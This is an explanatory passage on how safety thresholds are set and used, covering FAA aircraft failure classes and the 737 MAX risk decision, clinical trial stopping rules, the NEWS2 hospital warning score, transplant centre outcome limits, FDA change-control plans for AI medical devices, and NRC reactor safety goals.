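ETOPS limits apply to engines already in service, but manufacturers must also assess possible failures before an aircraft enters service. They classify each failure by its consequences, and more severe failures must be less likely. The classes below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

| Class of failure | Typical consequence | The failure may be at most | Guideline per flight-hour |
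|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | "Probable" | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly less margin for safety, possibly injuries | "Remote" | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much less margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | "Extremely remote" | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | "Extremely improbable" | 1 in a billion |

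A manufacturer whose design fails the legal standard must change it or go without approval. For the three more serious classes, the regulation sets that standard in words such as "extremely improbable". The figures are guidance, and a company may propose another way to show that it complies. For the two strictest classes, the FAA may accept a figure up to three times the guideline. Meeting the guideline does not guarantee approval, because the calculation may contain mistakes or doubtful assumptions.

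A single failure must not be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is, so critical systems need backups. Engineers can then estimate the chance that a system and its backup both fail, an event far too rare to measure in tests.

Backups are less useful if they can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a system fails once in 100,000 hours, and its backup fails silently once in a million hours. If mechanics check the backup every 1,000 hours, it will have failed, on average, one time in 2,000 when the crew needs it. The chance of losing both is then 1/100,000 × 1/2,000, or five in a billion per hour, which is too high for a catastrophic failure. Checking every 100 hours reduces that to 0.5 in a billion. Until 2024, US rules did not require inspections for such hidden faults, although manufacturers commonly specified them. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) introduced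 limits on dangerous combinations of two failures when one or both could stay hidden for more than one flight. It also made the necessary checks a binding part of the maintenance instructions.

This method depends on putting each failure in the right class. On the 737 MAX, software called MCAS could push the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. US accident investigators reported in 2019 that Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as major because it assumed pilots would correct it. The ban on single points of failure applies only where the result would be catastrophic, so this classification allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor. After the first MAX crash, an FAA office reviewed the approval and, in a February 2019 draft, found no breach of the rules.

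### Flight data without penalties

An airliner records hundreds of measurements on every flight. In a flight data monitoring programme, the airline downloads the recordings from ordinary flights and uses software to find *exceedances*, which are values outside limits the airline has chosen. An exceedance might be a descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute at 500 feet above the runway. If many crews descend too fast at the same airport, the airline can change its training or ask controllers for a different approach path.

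ICAO requires airlines to run flight data analysis programmes for aircraft above 27 tonnes and to keep them non-punitive. In the United States the programmes are voluntary, and a 2001 regulation, 14 CFR 13.401, bars the FAA from using data from an approved programme to take enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Airlines must have procedures for correcting the problems they find, but the regulation does not require a particular action at any particular value. At many airlines, only a *gatekeeper*, often a representative of the pilots' union, can find out who was flying and call the crew to ask what happened.

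The regulators' main reason was that a US airline that expected fines could decline to take part, and unions would have good reason to oppose the monitoring. Penalties could also make flying more dangerous. A pilot who feared punishment for a hard landing might float a long way down a wet runway to touch down gently, then run out of room to stop. An exceedance is poor evidence of a mistake anyway, since a gust can push a well-flown aircraft outside the limits.

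The drawback of keeping the data free of penalties is that the FAA can't use the recordings to discipline a careless pilot and must rely on the airline to deal with the problem. But the protection covers only punishment. If a landing exceeds the aircraft manufacturer's limits, mechanics must inspect the aircraft before it flies again, so the same recording can trigger an inspection while serving only as information about the pilot.

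### The decision to keep the 737 MAX flying

On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to stop the tail's horizontal surface from moving on its own. The agency later said it had already decided that the permanent fix was to redesign MCAS.

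FAA engineers completed a risk analysis on 3 December, using the agency's Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) describes the method, which in simplified form is

expected fatal accidents = expected failures × chance that a failure leads to a fatal accident

For the MAX, the engineers assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS activated by mistake. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, they estimated that without a fix to MCAS there would be more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths, even with the emergency directive in force. The estimate covered the lifetime of a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The committee put that lifetime at 30 years, while Good Morning America put it at about 45.

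However, the FAA expected MCAS to be fixed by July 2019, and even in March there were only 387 aircraft. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one per 9,600 aircraft-years. At that rate, 387 aircraft had about a 2% chance of a fatal crash in the seven months before the expected fix. This much lower risk helps explain how officials could think the wait acceptable.

But the 2% assumes that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly. If one in ten did, it would be over 20%, and if half did, the expected number of crashes before July would be about one. There was little evidence for the one-in-100 assumption. MCAS had misfired on two Lion Air flights, a day apart. One crew survived with the help of a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, and the other crashed. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a similar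 malfunction, and called the outcome catastrophic. In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to react in four seconds. The House Transportation Committee found no record that Boeing had shared the test result with the FAA. Pilots who had read the emergency directive should have done better than the Lion Air crews, but nobody had shown that they would do fifty times better.

No TARAM result grounds an aircraft by itself. FAA engineers compare the result with risk guidelines to help decide whether to recommend a mandatory correction, and a Corrective Action Review Board then accepts or rejects the recommendation. A 2012 FAA order, quoted by the National Academies, says that in "rare situations" engineers or managers may make a recommendation that is inconsistent with the guidelines, for reasons unrelated to the risk analysis.

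The board reviewed the MAX analysis on 11 December. By then the FAA had decided that MCAS needed correcting, but not whether the aircraft could carry passengers in the meantime. In 2021 the FAA's Seattle office, which oversees Boeing, wrote more specific rules for how urgently to act, based on the risk to the whole fleet over the next 90 days and the time until the accumulated risk reaches a guideline. With the 2018 assumptions, the chance of a crash within 90 days would have been about 1%. Those assumptions include the same guess about pilots, so a firmer rule would still have depended on that guess.

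FAA administrator Stephen Dickson, who took office after both crashes, defended the agency before Congress in December 2019. He called it "data-driven", said that no number of accidents was acceptable, and explained that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash at the time. Ali Bahrami, the head of aviation safety, told committee staff that pilots are part of the system and that the directive was an interim measure until the software was changed. He was not familiar with the details of the TARAM analysis.

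The committee's Democratic majority accused the FAA of gambling with the public's safety. It pointed out that Dickson's written answers contradicted the testimony by saying that the FAA had known after the Lion Air crash about the faulty sensor and MCAS's role. The full investigation took another year, but the FAA knew enough in November to require a redesign. Not knowing the complete cause was therefore a weak reason to keep the aircraft flying, and should have made the agency less confident in its estimate.

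Between the two crashes, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, bringing the total killed to 346. Other countries began grounding the aircraft. The FAA said on 11 March it had no data from which to draw conclusions, then grounded the MAX two days later, after satellite tracking and wreckage pointed to similarities between the crashes. Because no trigger grounded the aircraft automatically, the FAA had waited for proof that it was unsafe, when a trigger could have required proof that it was safe enough to keep flying.

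Congress then ordered an outside review of TARAM. The National Academies found that the method had no proper way to estimate how reliably crews would respond, and that the FAA had only one recognised expert in it. They also found that the FAA compared a single best estimate with its guidelines, without fully accounting for uncertainty. The panel recommended using a range instead. The decision is fairly clear if the whole range falls on one side of a guideline, but if the range straddles it, officials should gather more data or give more weight to other protections, such as backups and safety margins.

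The panel also found no documented process for independently reviewing the analyses or the decisions that followed. It cited the NRC's Reactor Oversight Process as an example, because the NRC publishes yearly assessments of it and outside bodies have evaluated it. According to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, the FAA declined to discuss its December 2018 analysis with the panel.

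## Which medical measurements oblige someone to act?

Researchers who run large medical trials usually write down, before they see any results, how much evidence of harm would make them consider stopping. The FAA had no comparable number of projected crashes at which it had to ground an aircraft. Hospitals also use thresholds to decide when a nurse must call a doctor, and for twelve years the US government used one to decide which transplant centres could keep their Medicare approval. Most of these thresholds are less automatic than a reactor trip, because they oblige someone to examine a patient or a set of results and then make a decision.

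### Why looking early causes false alarms

Suppose researchers compare patients who take a drug that has no effect with patients who take a placebo. They can summarise the difference between the groups as a *Z-score*, which is the difference divided by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance. If they test once, at the end, there is a 5% chance that Z will be above 1.96 or below −1.96. Most researchers accept that rate of false positives.

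A trial can last for years, and nobody wants to leave patients on a harmful drug until the planned end, so researchers look at the results along the way. Each extra look makes it more likely that Z will pass 1.96 by chance. With five looks, the false-positive rate rises to about 14%. Five tests on separate data would give a rate of 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The rate in a trial is lower because each look reuses the data from earlier looks, as the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* explains. The statistician Klim McPherson calculated in 1974 that ten looks raise the rate to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

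The remedy is to demand stronger evidence at each look. McPherson found that a 1.07% significance level at each of ten looks keeps the overall rate at 5%. Many trials instead use a method that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979. As SAS's *The SEQDESIGN Procedure* describes, it makes stopping very hard at first and gets close to the ordinary standard by the end. If researchers plan *K* equally spaced looks, the boundary at look *k* is

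critical Z = c × √(K / k)

where c is 2.040 for five looks and an overall false-positive rate of 5%.

| Look | Share of data collected | Z needed to stop | Equivalent significance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

The four earlier looks raise the final value only slightly above 1.96. The drawback is that a drug doing moderate harm can stay within the boundary for several looks.

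In large trials, an independent data monitoring committee reviews the interim results. Its members are usually doctors and statisticians who have no part in running the trial. They see the results for each group, while the researchers and patients do not know which treatment each patient is receiving. The committee can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop, or that participants receive a warning, and the sponsor decides whether to follow the recommendation. If the results cross a boundary, the committee must therefore discuss them, but it may still recommend continuing the trial.

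### The hormone trial of 2002

The Women's Health Initiative tested whether hormones taken after menopause prevent heart disease. One of its trials gave 8,506 women a daily tablet of oestrogen and progestin and 8,102 women a placebo, and was due to run until 2005. Doctors had prescribed the combination for years, and earlier observational studies had suggested it cut heart disease by 40% to 50%.

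Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring and reporting of the Women’s Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials*, describe how the stopping rule came about. Statisticians invented sets of interim results, some with benefits and harms at the same time, and asked each member of the monitoring board whether they would stop the trial. They then wrote a rule that matched the members' answers. The board would consider stopping for harm if two things happened together:

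- The Z-score for breast cancer or another monitored disease crossed its own O'Brien-Fleming boundary.
- A *global index*, which counted the first serious event each woman had from a list of diseases and other causes of death, had a Z-score below −1.0. (Negative scores meant that women on hormones were doing worse.)

The second condition kept the trial from being stopped over a single disease if the hormones were doing more good than harm overall. The rule also required less evidence for harm than for benefit, with an error rate of 10% for harm and 5% for benefit, because the participants were mostly healthy volunteers.

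By early 2000, women on hormones were having more heart attacks, strokes and blood clots in the lungs than women not taking hormones. Some of these differences would have passed an ordinary significance test, but none had crossed the boundary set for its disease. The board kept the trial going but told the researchers to warn all the participants, and to warn them again in 2001.

In early April 2002, statisticians found that the breast cancer score had reached −3.19, well beyond its boundary of −2.32, while the global index stood at −1.62. They added two more months of data before the next board meeting, which was eight weeks away, and the breast cancer score moved back to −2.92, still past the boundary. On 31 May the board unanimously recommended stopping the trial. The director of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which sponsored the trial, was at the meeting and accepted the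 recommendation. The participants learned the results by post in mid-July.

The rates below are per 10,000 women per year and come from *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002).

| Event | Hormones | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 37 | 30 |
| Stroke | 29 | 21 |
| Blood clot in the lungs | 16 | 8 |
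| Invasive breast cancer | 38 | 30 |
| Colorectal cancer | 10 | 16 |
| Hip fracture | 10 | 15 |
| Any event in the global index | 170 | 151 |
| Death from any cause | 52 | 53 |

More than three months passed between the threshold crossing and the letters. At the trial's average excess of 19 events per 10,000 women per year, that delay would have led to about five extra serious events among the women taking hormones. The delay also gave the board some assurance that it was not ending a very large trial because of a fluke.

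The crossing also depended on how the statisticians measured breast cancer. They expected hormones to take years to affect cancer risk, so the plan gave each case a weight that rose steadily from zero when a woman joined to its full value after ten years. Without the weights, the breast cancer score in the February data was −2.05, which would not have crossed the boundary. The main published analysis left the weights out for simplicity, and critics questioned whether the breast cancer finding was real. Anderson and colleagues concede that showing the planned analysis as well might have prevented those doubts. The weighting is easier to defend because the researchers chose it before they had any results. It also fitted what happened, since the two groups had similar breast cancer rates for about four years and then diverged. For heart disease, however, the weights hid an early harm, with a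 weighted score of −1.23 and an unweighted score of −2.09. The board had asked in 1998 to see both scores because of such early effects.

A parallel trial, which gave oestrogen alone to women who had had a hysterectomy, ended without crossing any boundary. In late 2003, its stroke score was −2.54, just short of the −2.79 boundary, and the global index was neutral. The board could not agree on whether to continue. The institute had a separate committee review the results, then stopped the trial in February 2004 because of the strokes and because it no longer expected any benefit for the heart. Both decisions used the boundaries as a reference, but people had to weigh a higher risk of stroke against fewer hip fractures.

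### A score at the bedside

On a hospital ward, staff may have to make a decision about a patient within minutes. British hospitals use the second version of the National Early Warning Score, known as NEWS2. Staff give each vital sign 0 points if it is normal and up to 3 if far from normal, add 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen, and look up the total on a chart.

Take an invented patient, a 70-year-old man with a chest infection. The points for each reading are in brackets.

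| Measurement | 8 a.m. | Noon | 1 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 18 (0) | 22 (2) | 24 (2) |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% (0) | 94% (1) | 94% (1) |
| Air or extra oxygen | Air (0) | Air (0) | Oxygen (2) |
| Systolic blood pressure | 118 (0) | 108 (1) | 104 (1) |
| Pulse | 92 (1) | 96 (1) | 112 (2) |
| Consciousness | Alert (0) | Alert (0) | Alert (0) |
| Temperature | 38.2 °C (1) | 38.4 °C (1) | 38.6 °C (1) |
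| **Total** | **2** | **6** | **9** |

The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) sets out what must happen next. If the total is 1 to 4, a registered nurse must assess the patient and staff must repeat the measurements at least every four to six hours. At noon the man passes the threshold of 5, so the nurse must tell the medical team immediately and request an urgent assessment, and checks become hourly. At 1 p.m. his total is past the second threshold, 7, so staff must monitor him continuously and inform a doctor of at least specialist registrar rank. A team that can manage a blocked airway must assess him as an emergency and consider moving him to intensive care.

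None of his readings looks alarming alone, which is the argument for adding them up. A patient can have a total score of 12 without scoring 3 on any single measurement. The score also helps nurses persuade busy doctors to act, because "he's a nine" is harder to put off than "he doesn't look right". Clinicians still decide on treatment, and they can change how often staff check a patient. The college can only recommend the score, but NHS England has endorsed it, and the regulator that inspects English hospitals treats its use as a quality standard.

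### Do the scores save lives?

NEWS is good at identifying patients who are about to get worse. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* (Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues, 2026) combines 21 systematic reviews covering 343 studies. In emergency departments, a randomly chosen patient who died within 24 hours had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not about 88% of the time.

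Evidence that the scores prevent deaths is much weaker. Cochrane's 2021 review *Checklists and specialist teams to recognise and manage sick people in hospital* found four randomised trials with a total of 455,226 patients. Based on these trials, introducing a score together with a rapid response team may make little or no difference to deaths, although Cochrane had low confidence in that result. In one trial with 364,094 patients, the odds that a patient died, had an unexpected cardiac arrest or had an unplanned admission to intensive care were 2% lower with the system, with a plausible range from 17% lower to 16% higher.

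Two later trials of electronic systems were more encouraging. In the first, 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals began using an automatic sepsis alert at different times, in random order. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the system alerted a patient's nurse and doctor when at least two of three signs were abnormal, and that they were expected to acknowledge the alert and record their response. Patients on wards with the alert were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days, according to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality*. After an alert, staff were more than twice as likely to order intravenous fluids as staff on wards not yet using the system.

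The second trial tested a machine-learning system called CONCERN. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, nurses who are worried about a patient check more often and at unusual times, and CONCERN converts those patterns into an hourly risk score for the whole care team. Among about 60,900 hospital stays, patients whose teams saw the scores had a 36% lower risk of death. That is a remarkably large effect for a score that supports clinicians' decisions, and the result needs to be repeated elsewhere.

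The two trials suggest that a warning can help when it reaches the right people quickly and changes what they do. Neither trial tested NEWS2, so they do not show that its thresholds save lives. The older trials may have found so little effect partly because ward staff without a formal score still take vital signs and call for help.

Each alarm also takes attention that the same few people need for other alarms. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients are about to deteriorate badly. A score that correctly flags 16 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other patients will produce 98 false alarms and 16 real ones, or about six to one. Doctors who learn to expect false alarms may respond more slowly to real ones.

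In the first version of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a single reading bad enough to score 3 called for the same response as a total score of 5. In an analysis of a large set of patients, responding this way to a single 3 increased the workload by 40% but caught only 3% more of the patients who came to harm. The Royal College of Physicians (2017) therefore changed the trigger in NEWS2. A single 3 still requires hourly checks and a review by the patient's own medical team, but it no longer requires the same response as a total of 5.

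Some people with chronic lung disease should have an oxygen saturation of only 88% to 92%, and the original score could endanger them. Such a patient could get 3 points for low oxygen and 2 for receiving extra oxygen, enough to trigger an urgent alert while their saturation was in the right range. Staff could lower the score by giving more oxygen, but too much can cause carbon dioxide to build up to dangerous levels in these patients. The college gave NEWS2 a second oxygen scale for them, which gives 0 points within their target range and adds points if their saturation rises too high on oxygen.

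### When a transplant centre had too many deaths

In 2007, Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older and disabled people, began to apply a threshold to whole transplant centres. Its approval of a centre would depend partly on how many patients died, and how many transplanted organs failed, within a year of the operation. Medicare also covers most Americans with kidney failure, so a centre that loses its approval may have to close.

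A national registry calculated how many deaths and organ failures each centre should expect, given the condition of its patients and the organs they received. The centre's results were unacceptable if the actual number, for either deaths or organ failures, crossed three limits at once:

- actual − expected was more than 3
- actual ÷ expected was more than 1.5
- the one-sided p-value was below 0.05, which means that a centre of average quality would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so badly

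Four invented centres show why the rule needed all three. (The p-values assume that deaths occur independently.)

| Expected deaths | Actual deaths | Difference | Ratio | p-value | Result in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 4.0 | 0.02 | Acceptable |
| 40 | 55 | 15 | 1.38 | 0.01 | Acceptable |
| 6 | 10 | 4 | 1.67 | 0.08 | Acceptable |
| 6 | 11 | 5 | 1.83 | 0.04 | Unacceptable |

The difference test kept the first centre, where a few deaths could multiply the rate, from being flagged. The ratio test did the same for the second, which was so large that even a modest shortfall was statistically significant. The third might have been unlucky. Using the p-value alone would have flagged up to one in twenty average centres at every assessment.

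A centre that failed did not automatically lose its approval. It could ask Medicare to consider mitigating factors, such as a natural disaster or a lack of other centres nearby, and some centres signed agreements that gave them time to improve under outside supervision.

The ratio test became stricter even though the limit stayed at 1.5, because it compared each centre with a national average that was improving. If 8% of transplanted organs fail in the first year nationally, a ratio of 1.5 allows a centre to lose 12%. If the national figure falls to 5%, the same ratio allows only 7.5%, so a centre could fail the test with results that would once have been better than average. In 2016 Medicare raised the limit to 1.85. The fourth centre in the table, with a ratio of 1.83, would have passed under the new limit, although one more death would have put it over.

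In 2019 Medicare stopped using the outcome test to decide whether existing transplant centres could keep their approval, partly out of concern that the test had made them avoid riskier patients and organs. New centres still had to meet outcome standards for their first approval, and the national transplant network continued to review results at all centres.

### Limits for updating a medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses thresholds agreed in advance to regulate AI devices that change after authorisation. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a hip implant better than software that its maker could improve every few months by training it on new scans. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device.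 If a later change follows the plan, the manufacturer can release it without a new submission.

In its final guidance for AI devices, from December 2024, the FDA asks a manufacturer to describe the changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The testing plan must include *acceptance criteria*, the results that an updated version has to achieve.

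A hypothetical program looks for bleeding in brain scans, and its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners. Each new version must detect at least 92% of bleeds and correctly clear at least 88% of normal scans, using test images from hospitals that supplied no training data. The manufacturer can release a version that scores 94% and 89%, but not one that scores 96% and 86%. If a version misses either threshold, the manufacturer must keep the old one in service, improve the new one or ask the FDA for an ordinary review. Making the software look for tumours would also require a new review, however well it performed, because the plan covers only bleeding.

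Meeting these limits permits the manufacturer to act, whereas crossing a reactor's limit forces a shutdown. The manufacturer still cannot legally release a significant change outside the plan without a new authorisation. The FDA's main work is to decide, before anyone knows the results, whether the tests and limits are strict enough. The manufacturer then runs the tests itself and keeps records that FDA inspectors can examine.

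Repeated looks are also a problem when manufacturers test their own software. A manufacturer could retrain its software ten times, test every version on the same images and release the first one that passes. Some versions would pass by luck, just as a useless drug sometimes looks effective if researchers check the results often enough. A good plan therefore has to set the score that a new version must reach and limit how often the manufacturer can reuse its test images.

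## How is the number chosen?

People who set a safety threshold can start from the risk they think the public should tolerate, divide an overall limit among many possible failures, look at organisations' past performance, or compare the consequences of a false alarm with those of a miss. Most then add a margin. The NRC has tried nearly all of these methods and has documented its reasoning in detail.

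### A small fraction of everyday risk

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required reactors to provide "adequate protection" to the public, but Congress left the regulator to decide what that meant in practice. For two decades nobody had a good way to calculate the chance of a serious reactor accident, so regulators imagined severe accidents and required plants to cope with them. The first full risk study appeared in 1975. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential commission told the NRC to explain more clearly how safe it wanted reactors to be.

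The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes what followed. After public workshops, a first draft and a two-year trial of a second, the NRC adopted its safety goals in August 1986. People near a plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health, and the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other ways of generating electricity. Two numerical objectives make these goals more precise:

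- For an average person within a mile of the site, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying of cancer from all other causes.

The NRC thought 0.1% low enough that people living nearby would have no special concern about the plant. It added that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant, and many industry commenters had wanted 1%. Britain's nuclear regulator instead uses two limits. According to Koessler and colleagues, it calls a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable and one below 1 in a million "broadly acceptable".

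Engineers can't easily design a pump to meet a limit on cancer deaths. They need a limit on something more directly related to the equipment, and the usual choice is *core damage frequency*, the yearly chance of an accident that badly damages the reactor's fuel. Analysts estimate it by listing the chains of failures that could lead to such an accident and adding up their probabilities. Estimating deaths would also require modeling how radioactive material escapes and who is in its path. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, describes the health calculation as more complex and expensive for this reason.

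*Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) describes how NRC staff turned the health objectives into working limits. The second limit concerns a *large early release*, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave.

| Step | Prompt deaths | Cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk from other causes | 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% of that risk | 5 in 10 million | 2 in a million |
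| Chance that the assumed worst release kills a given person nearby | 3% | 0.4% |
| Frequency of accidents that would just meet the objective | 1.7 in 100,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Working limit after rounding down | 1 in 100,000 for a large early release | 1 in 10,000 for core damage |

The fourth row is the second divided by the third. If all 95 US reactors were exactly at the limit for core damage, the country could expect one such accident about every 105 years.

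Both starting figures change over time. Accidental deaths have risen because of drug overdoses, and counting overdoses would raise the objective for prompt deaths from 5 to 6.8 in 10 million. A reactor could then pose a greater risk to its neighbours and still meet the goal. White doubts that overdoses belong in the calculation, since the goal refers to accidents to which Americans are "generally exposed". The cancer death rate fell from 2 per 1,000 in 1999 to 1.4 in 2022, which would make the cancer objective stricter.

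The third row comes from a risk study of a single plant, Surry in Virginia. For cancer, the staff used the deadliest release in the study, which accounted for only 0.2% of Surry's total cancer risk. That makes the limit very cautious for Surry, but other plants have different designs and surroundings. The Union of Concerned Scientists has also objected that plant risk studies cover only damage to the reactor core, although used fuel in storage pools is a serious hazard too.

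The 1-in-10,000 limit is also older than this derivation. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's panel of outside experts, proposed it as a goal in 1980. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, proposed the same figure in 1981 because it would limit accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to about one in several decades. The NRC included the figure in both drafts of its policy, dropped it from the final version and brought it back in 1990 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". The staff's arithmetic therefore shows that a figure already in use is strict enough to meet the health objectives, not why people chose it.

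Exceeding the benchmark does not shut a plant down. In 1990 the commissioners judged risk estimates too uncertain to use as licensing requirements, and the commission later rejected a 2023 staff proposal to make the health objectives a requirement for new kinds of reactor. The benchmark matters more when the NRC wants to order safety improvements beyond the legal minimum. The agency must show that an improvement would increase safety substantially and be worth its cost, and a cut in core damage frequency of at least 1 in 10,000 a year clearly counts as substantial.

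### Dividing up a total

The FAA's guideline for catastrophic failures, one in a billion per flight-hour, came from sharing out a total. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in an aviation trade magazine, gives the reasoning behind it:

1. In the 1970s, aircraft worldwide had about four accidents per million hours of operation.
2. Faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or four per 10 million hours.
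3. New aircraft should be safer than old ones, so regulators set a target of one per 10 million hours for all systems together.
4. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident. Sharing the target equally among them gives each one in a billion per hour.

Another common version starts from one serious accident per million hours and reaches one in 10 million without the third step. The two versions give the same answer from starting points that differ by a factor of four, so the result is only a rough order of magnitude.

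The figure of 100 is an assumption, and nobody counts the failures on each new design and adjusts the shares. An aircraft with 300 such failures, each exactly at the guideline, would have three times the intended total risk. The chance of an accident also grows with the size of the fleet. Suppose 4,800 aircraft, the number the FAA expected for the 737 MAX, each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, a total of 432 million hours. A single type of failure at the guideline would have about a 35% chance of happening at least once. If all 100 were at the guideline, the fleet would have about 43 accidents on average. Yet the legal standard behind the number, "extremely improbable", means that engineers do not expect the failure to happen in the whole life of all aircraft of that type.

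The FAA warns that the values are not goals for accident rates, and that a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience suggests the failure can happen. It has kept the values first derived for Concorde because aircraft designed with them, and with backups for critical systems, have proved acceptably safe in service. That record now supports the number better than the original division does. It is less useful for a new technology, which has no service record. Even for aircraft, Vertical points out, no systematic process checks whether the assumptions in a safety assessment remain true throughout their life.

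Dividing an overall limit into separate limits stops designers from relying on a single protection. The NRC's advisers recommended a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage and a limit of 1 in 10 on the chance that the containment building then fails. Multiplying the two gives a combined limit of 1 in 100,000 a year. A plant with an excellent cooling system and a weak containment building could meet the combined limit but not the containment limit.

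### Starting from past performance

The NRC's colour boundaries for scrams (rapid reactor shutdowns) are 3, 6 and 25 per 7,000 hours. They are unevenly spaced because the NRC chose the lowest by a different method from the other two. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), the industry's trade association supplied charts of each plant's highest recorded value for each indicator. The NRC then set the lowest boundary, between Green and White, so that about 95% of plants would be Green. In 2016, for example, Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey crossed this boundary with its fourth unplanned scram. Lochbaum (2016), in *Reactor Oversight Process*, describes a White indicator as a warning flag raised before declining performance affects risk.

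The NRC considered a common alternative, the average plus two standard deviations, but the worst plants would have distorted it. Suppose ten plants have one scram each, nine have two each and the worst has four. The alternative puts the boundary at 3.1. If the worst plant has 12 scrams instead, the boundary rises to 6.7, so one plant's decline makes the standard easier for every plant to meet. Under the 95% method, a boundary of 2 works in both cases.

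For the higher boundaries, analysts used 25 computer models of plant risk to work out how high an indicator would have to go to raise core damage frequency by a given amount. Yellow starts at an increase of 1 in 100,000 a year, and Red at 1 in 10,000. The Yellow figure came from existing NRC guidance, which does not accept a larger increase when a company asks to change its licence permanently. The staff reasoned that poor performance would also raise the risk permanently if nobody corrected it. The NRC had no clear numerical definition of unacceptable risk to use for Red, so the staff set it ten times higher than Yellow, at an increase equal to the whole benchmark for core damage frequency.

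This method did not work for every indicator. For some, the calculated risk hardly changed even when the indicator changed a lot, and for others the staff could not link the indicator to risk. In those cases, they used limits from plant licences or their own professional judgment, and left some indicators without a Yellow or Red band. The same scram rate can also add much more risk at one plant than at another.

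The staff tested the indicators on 17 reactors that the NRC had already rated. The indicators generally separated the best reactors from the worst, but did less well with those in the middle. The test offers only limited support for the indicators, because the NRC later replaced the old ratings as too subjective.

A boundary drawn from past performance identifies unusual plants, not necessarily dangerous ones. If every plant had been badly run in the 1990s, 95% of them would still have been Green. The NRC partly dealt with this by checking that a plant at the Green-White boundary would add less than 1 in 100,000 to its core damage frequency. A fixed boundary also catches fewer plants as they improve, and by 2006 indicators were Green more than 99% of the time. But redrawing the boundary every year would always mark one plant in twenty as a poor performer, however safe they all were. Medicare's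 transplant centres had a similar problem when a rising national average made their test harder to pass.

### Weighing the two errors

A threshold can also come directly from the costs of being wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. C(false alarm) is the extra cost of acting when there is no danger, and C(miss) is the extra cost of failing to act when there is. The expected costs are

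acting: (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

not acting: p × C(miss)

Acting is the better choice when the second is larger than the first, which happens when

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

At the ski resort with the wind gauge, stopping the lift on a safe afternoon costs €20,000 in refunds, and a chair that strikes a tower costs €10 million in injuries and damage. The resort should stop the lift when the chance of a strike exceeds 20,000 / 10,020,000, or about 0.2%. If engineers put that chance at 0.05% in gusts of 50 km/h, 0.25% at 60 and 1% at 70, the resort should stop the lift at 60, where running it has an expected cost of €25,000, against €19,950 for stopping. If the manager instead puts the cost of an accident at €2 million, the threshold rises to about 1%, and the lift keeps running until gusts reach about 70.

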